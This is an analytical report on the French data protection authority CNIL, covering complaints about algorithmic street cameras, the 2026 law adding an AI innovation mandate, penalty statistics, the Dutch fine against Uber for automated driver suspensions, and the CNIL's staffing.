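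This sequence is roughly what the association had feared in 2022, but it is weaker evidence that the CNIL was responsible. Governments and many deputies wanted the technology, and they might have authorised it with fewer safeguards if the CNIL had simply called for a ban.

### Unlawful use outside the Games

La Quadrature du Net's *Plainte au titre de l’article 38 de la loi no 78-17* is a complaint to the CNIL against the interior minister about street cameras in general, including algorithmic ones. The association made it on behalf of 15,248 people who gave it a mandate between May and September 2022. In it, the association argues that the minister shares responsibility for each town's cameras, because prefects under the minister's authority approve them and a state fund helps pay for them. If the CNIL agreed, it could affect cameras across the country with a single decision instead of going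 from town to town.

The complaint also accuses the CNIL of inspecting street cameras less and less. It points out that in 30% of the inspections described in the CNIL's 2011 report, the cameras had no authorisation from the prefect.

The CNIL had made some uses of video analysis a priority for inspection in its plan for 2022 to 2024. In November 2023 the news outlet Disclose reported that the interior ministry and several towns were using BriefCam, video analysis software with facial recognition. The next month the CNIL decided to inspect four of the ministry's services. It also inspected eight towns that used this type of software.

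The CNIL found no live analysis of street images by the national police or gendarmerie. But investigators had been using image-analysis software on recordings since 2015, and the interior ministry did not recognise which legal rules applied until 2023. The CNIL therefore received the required declarations years late or not at all. It also learned that investigators had illegally used facial recognition in one case.

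In a formal notice of November 2024, the CNIL ordered the ministry to send the missing documents and remove or restrict the facial recognition function. It also sent formal notices to six of the eight towns. That proportion cannot be applied to France as a whole, because the CNIL chose towns it knew had the software, and some of the six may only have failed to inform people properly about lawful statistical uses.

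The association's criticism is largely fair. The CNIL reacted to the Disclose report within weeks, but by then the ministry had used the software for eight years. The CNIL can partly blame the ministry, which had not declared the software. That excuse is weaker for towns, because La Quadrature du Net had told the CNIL in March 2022 that Roubaix and many others had BriefCam. The CNIL did not issue orders to comply until more than two and a half years later. Denis's replies at the December 2025 hearing covered the Games but not this delay.

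Complaints about unlawful use continued after the notices. The Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025) records a debate, held on the day of Denis's hearing, in which a deputy complained that towns had already equipped themselves with algorithmic video surveillance in breach of the law. Toulouse's municipal police tested software from Orasio until 1 February 2026, more than a year after the notices, and Jusquiame describes the legal position as unclear. The test was probably unlawful if the police used the software to detect offences live, but searching recordings for a judge would have been allowed. Orasio's co-founder Florian Fournier had said in May 2025 that, if the law ever permitted it, the company was technically ready to recognise a person live from a photograph.

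## Whether the CNIL should promote innovation or concentrate on enforcement

In 2024 the French AI Commission proposed adding innovation to the CNIL's mandate, changing the membership of its College and increasing its resources. People will question the CNIL's work if patient records leak, but they are unlikely to blame it if a company gives up on a diagnostic tool. This gives the CNIL a reason to be too careful, and a duty to consider innovation might correct for that. People who find the CNIL too permissive worry that it will become an adviser to the companies it is supposed to police.

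Denis's position was already close to the commission's on part of this. In January 2024 she wrote that the College's outside experts should include people who could represent organisations that use data, particularly private companies, and others who could represent citizens. She also said the CNIL still needed more staff.

### Article 23 of the simplification bill

The government put the new mandate into a bill to simplify economic life. It tabled the bill on 24 April 2024, according to CNGTC's *Loi de simplification de la vie économique*. Article 23 required the CNIL to take innovation into account in all its work and to promote attention to it, but did not mention AI. The Sénat added AI in the version it passed that October, according to its *Projet de loi de simplification de la vie économique* (2024). Under that version, the CNIL would use its guidance to promote AI innovation that respects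 privacy, and could set up support programmes for organisations.

In March 2025 a committee of the Assemblée nationale removed most of this by adopting *Amendement n° CS224* (Terlier and Bothorel, 2025), which cut a reference to algorithms and AI. Terlier and Bothorel wanted to return to the government's text. They thought it too early to give the CNIL a special role in AI when France had not decided which authorities would enforce the EU AI Act. They also found the addition redundant, since a general duty to consider innovation already covered AI, and thought it would favour AI over other technologies.

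The sentence on promoting AI innovation seems to have been removed at the same stage. *Amendement n° CS1263* (Bonnet, Belluco and colleagues, 2025), a Green proposal, would have rewritten it so that the CNIL would promote AI that respects human rights and does less harm to the environment. The amendment fell, presumably because the sentence had already been removed.

The Greens tried again in April, before the full house. *Amendement n° 2229 (Rect)* (Bonnet, Belluco and colleagues, 2025) would have deleted the duty to promote innovation, on the grounds that the CNIL's role is to study how innovation affects people's rights. *Amendement n° 2224* (Bonnet, Belluco and colleagues, 2025) would have explicitly added AI to the CNIL's existing duty to follow changes in technology.

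Two deputies, Alloncle and Michoux (2025), proposed in *Amendement n° CS1167* that the CNIL give innovation priority over privacy and data protection, arguing that its "zeal" in imposing penalties was discouraging companies. The committee rejected the amendment, which would have been hard to apply in any case because a French law cannot release the CNIL from enforcing the GDPR.

La France insoumise wanted to delete Article 23. Nosbé, Abomangoli and colleagues (2025), in *Amendement n° CS249*, called it useless at best and harmful at worst. They pointed out that the CNIL already advised companies, in about 1,600 consultations a year, and reported that the Conseil d'État had recommended dropping the provisions. Their more serious objection was to secrecy. To encourage companies to come forward, the Sénat had exempted the support programmes' documents from the public's general right to see administrative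 files. The committee rejected this amendment too.

Both of the Sénat's references to AI were back in the final text, which Sénat records show parliament adopted in April 2026. Article 23 had become Article 59. It tells the CNIL to do the following:

- use its guidance to promote AI innovation that respects privacy and data protection
- take innovation into account in all areas of its work
- promote attention to innovation in the use of personal data, particularly in algorithms and AI

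It also allows the support programmes and keeps the exemption for documents, except where they concern a public service entrusted to the organisation that uses the data. A job applicant, for example, probably could not see what the CNIL had told a recruitment company about its ranking software. Companies will admit to problems more readily if their competitors cannot read about them. But the exemption also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the CNIL is being too accommodating, as the critics on this side suspect.

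Article 60 requires the CNIL to consult bodies representing the sectors concerned when it draws up guidance. Bothorel and Travert (2025) proposed this requirement in *Amendement n° CS517*, noting that the CNIL had no obligation to consult. The CNIL had nevertheless consulted on its AI guidance sheets. The same article raises the maximum fine under the simplified penalty procedure to €100,000 for organisations with a worldwide turnover above €50 million, so parliament did not simply choose innovation over enforcement. Article 60 does not change the membership of the College.

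The bill became law on 26 May 2026, after the Constitutional Council struck out provisions with no link to the original bill. Corte costituzionale's *Conseil constitutionnel, decisione n. 2026-903 DC del 21 maggio 2026* (2026), a summary by the Italian constitutional court's research service, does not mention the CNIL's mandate among the provisions struck out. Article 59 should have been at fairly low risk of removal because it grew out of the government's own Article 23, while Article 60 was at greater risk because deputies had added it.

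Article 59 will probably change the CNIL's priorities more than its decisions. The restricted committee still has to apply the GDPR when it considers a penalty, and a company cannot defend a breach by calling it innovative. Another part of the same bill might matter more to a health start-up. It requires the CNIL to publish a programme of the standard conditions it plans to adopt, including for the most common uses of health data. It also gives data holders three months, renewable once, to hand over the data after a project is authorised or has declared that it meets the standard conditions. That deadline, which was due to apply eighteen months after the law, addresses the wait for data extraction, which a new mandate for the CNIL would not reduce.

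### Denis's case for doing both

Denis did not comment on Article 23 at the Assemblée nationale hearing of December 2025, though the bill was still before parliament. Her general position was close to the government's original text. She said the CNIL's philosophy was to support innovation with the necessary safeguards and its aim was "balanced regulation", in which it both helps and inspects organisations.

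In her 2024 written answers, Denis summed up the CNIL's method as "consult, clarify, control". The CNIL talks to the industry, publishes what it expects and then inspects. She regarded fines as one of several ways to make organisations comply, but she also argued that the GDPR makes inspections more necessary because it leaves organisations to judge their own compliance.

Denis's best example is cookies, the small files that advertisers use to track people online. The CNIL wanted users to be able to refuse them on the first screen, and worked on this with the industry for three years. It also imposed fines, which totalled €953 million from 2019 to April 2026, including €903 million against the largest foreign platforms. Denis told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that month that European authorities often attach an order to a fine, so that a company has to change its practices rather than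 pay to keep breaking the law.

The CNIL then used the same approach for mobile apps. After it updated its recommendations in April 2025, it opened about ten investigations, and by December Denis expected three of them to lead to corrective measures soon.

Consulting companies, clarifying the rules and then inspecting is a good answer to the claim that support and enforcement are incompatible. A company can hardly complain about an inspection if the CNIL has told it beforehand what to do, and inspectors learn which parts of the guidance do not work. But this depends on the CNIL actually carrying out inspections, as it clearly did on cookies. On AI it has published guidance since 2024, but Denis did not describe a comparable programme of inspections for developers who train models. Until there is one, critics can reasonably say that the CNIL has mostly consulted and clarified.

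### What the penalty figures show

The deputy Éric Martineau shared La Quadrature du Net's complaint about weak enforcement. At the December 2025 hearing, he raised concerns about data breaches, said that penalties were relatively few and asked why the CNIL did not impose them more systematically.

Denis reported that 628 inspections over 2024 and 2025 had led to 550 corrective measures, including 305 formal notices and 148 penalties. That is about one penalty for every four inspections and one formal notice for every two. The other 97 measures were presumably milder, such as reminders of legal duties.

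A penalty rate of 24% does not show that the CNIL is lenient, because the rate depends on which organisations it inspects. The rate would rise if inspectors visited only the worst offenders and fall if they chose more organisations at random, with no change in how strict the CNIL is. Many organisations also correct the problem after a formal notice, which protects people sooner than a long penalty procedure would. The penalties and inspections do not match exactly either, since some of the 2024 penalties must have followed inspections in earlier years.

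Comparing penalties with complaints would make the CNIL look lenient, but this comparison is worse because the CNIL can settle many complaints with a letter, for example when a shop ignores a request to delete an account. The CNIL received nearly 18,000 complaints in 2024 and 28% more in 2025, and imposed about one penalty for every 280.

The CNIL became stricter under Denis, but more slowly than she had intended. Penalties of all kinds rose from 11 in 2018 to 42 in 2023, and averaged 74 a year after that. In January 2024 Denis wanted about a hundred penalties a year under the simplified procedure, which parliament had introduced in 2022. By December 2025 the CNIL had imposed 119 since the procedure began, which would be only 60 a year even if all of them had fallen in the last two years. She had also expected to keep formal investigations at 300 to 400 a year, and the CNIL carried out 314,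 near the bottom of that range.

The size of the fines does not support Alloncle and Michoux's complaint about zeal very well either. Between 2019 and January 2024, ten penalties against major digital companies accounted for €510 million of the €594 million in fines. The 24 simplified penalties of 2023 totalled €264,500, an average of about €11,000. A small company could find the rules burdensome, but it was not very likely to receive a ruinous fine.

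Denis gave no separate figure for AI. Some of the Olympic inspections and at least seven of the formal notices concerned it, and those seven notices were all about video analysis software. The remaining cases could be about other matters, such as marketing emails or weak passwords. The totals therefore don't show whether the CNIL is strict or lenient on AI, and both sides could argue their case much better if the CNIL counted AI cases separately.

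### The Uber decision

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber nearly €825 million for letting software suspend its drivers. It was the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The GDPR generally forbids leaving decisions that seriously affect people to software alone, whether or not the software uses AI in the narrow sense.

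The Dutch data protection authority imposed the fine because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main establishment leads cross-border cases. The case began in France, where the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the CNIL in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The CNIL then worked with the Dutch authority on the checks and the evidence, and later examined the draft decision.

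The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked some of those with low ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivation. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, so the courts could still reduce or cancel the fine.

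The case shows that data protection law can already lead to severe penalties for automated decisions, without the AI Act. Counting French penalties also understates what the CNIL does, since this one will appear in the Dutch figures. But it is hard to call the case a success for the CNIL's enforcement, because the drivers waited six years for a decision about events that had ended by 2022, and the CNIL could not have imposed the fine itself.

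Stricter enforcement in the cases the CNIL leads might affect French companies more than their largest American rivals. A French AI start-up will normally answer to the CNIL, but Denis pointed out that most of the very large non-European companies have their European headquarters outside France, so under the GDPR the CNIL often has to press its counterparts to act. Cookies are an exception, because a different EU directive applies to them and the CNIL can fine foreign platforms directly.

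### What more staff would change

The CNIL had 200 posts when Denis arrived in 2019 and 288 in January 2024. She says her British and German counterparts have three to four times as many. The comparison is a little rough, since the British authority also handles freedom of information, and Germany divides the work between federal and regional authorities.

The 44% increase in staff roughly matched the growth in complaints between 2018 and 2023. Since then, complaints have kept rising while staff numbers have barely changed. Denis told deputies in December 2025 that new EU laws were adding to the CNIL's work, and that she worried it would fail to meet expectations without more resources. Over two years, the CNIL had also answered 2,679 requests for advice and handled 1,040 health files.

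More staff would help the CNIL address complaints about delay, which come from both sides. It could answer health researchers sooner, give small companies more specific advice about training data and follow up reports of unlawful cameras in less than two and a half years. It could also get closer to its target for simplified penalties. This may be why the AI Commission, which wanted a more helpful CNIL, and the La France insoumise deputy Jean-François Coulomme, who wanted organisations to collect much less data, both thought it lacked capacity. But Coulomme concluded that no amount of inspection would be enough unless organisations cut their data collection in this way.

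More staff would not settle the disputes about the rules themselves, such as prior authorisation for health research or a ban on algorithmic cameras. Even with fifty more people, the CNIL would still have to decide how many should advise companies and how many should inspect them, and Article 59 gives it a reason to favour advice.
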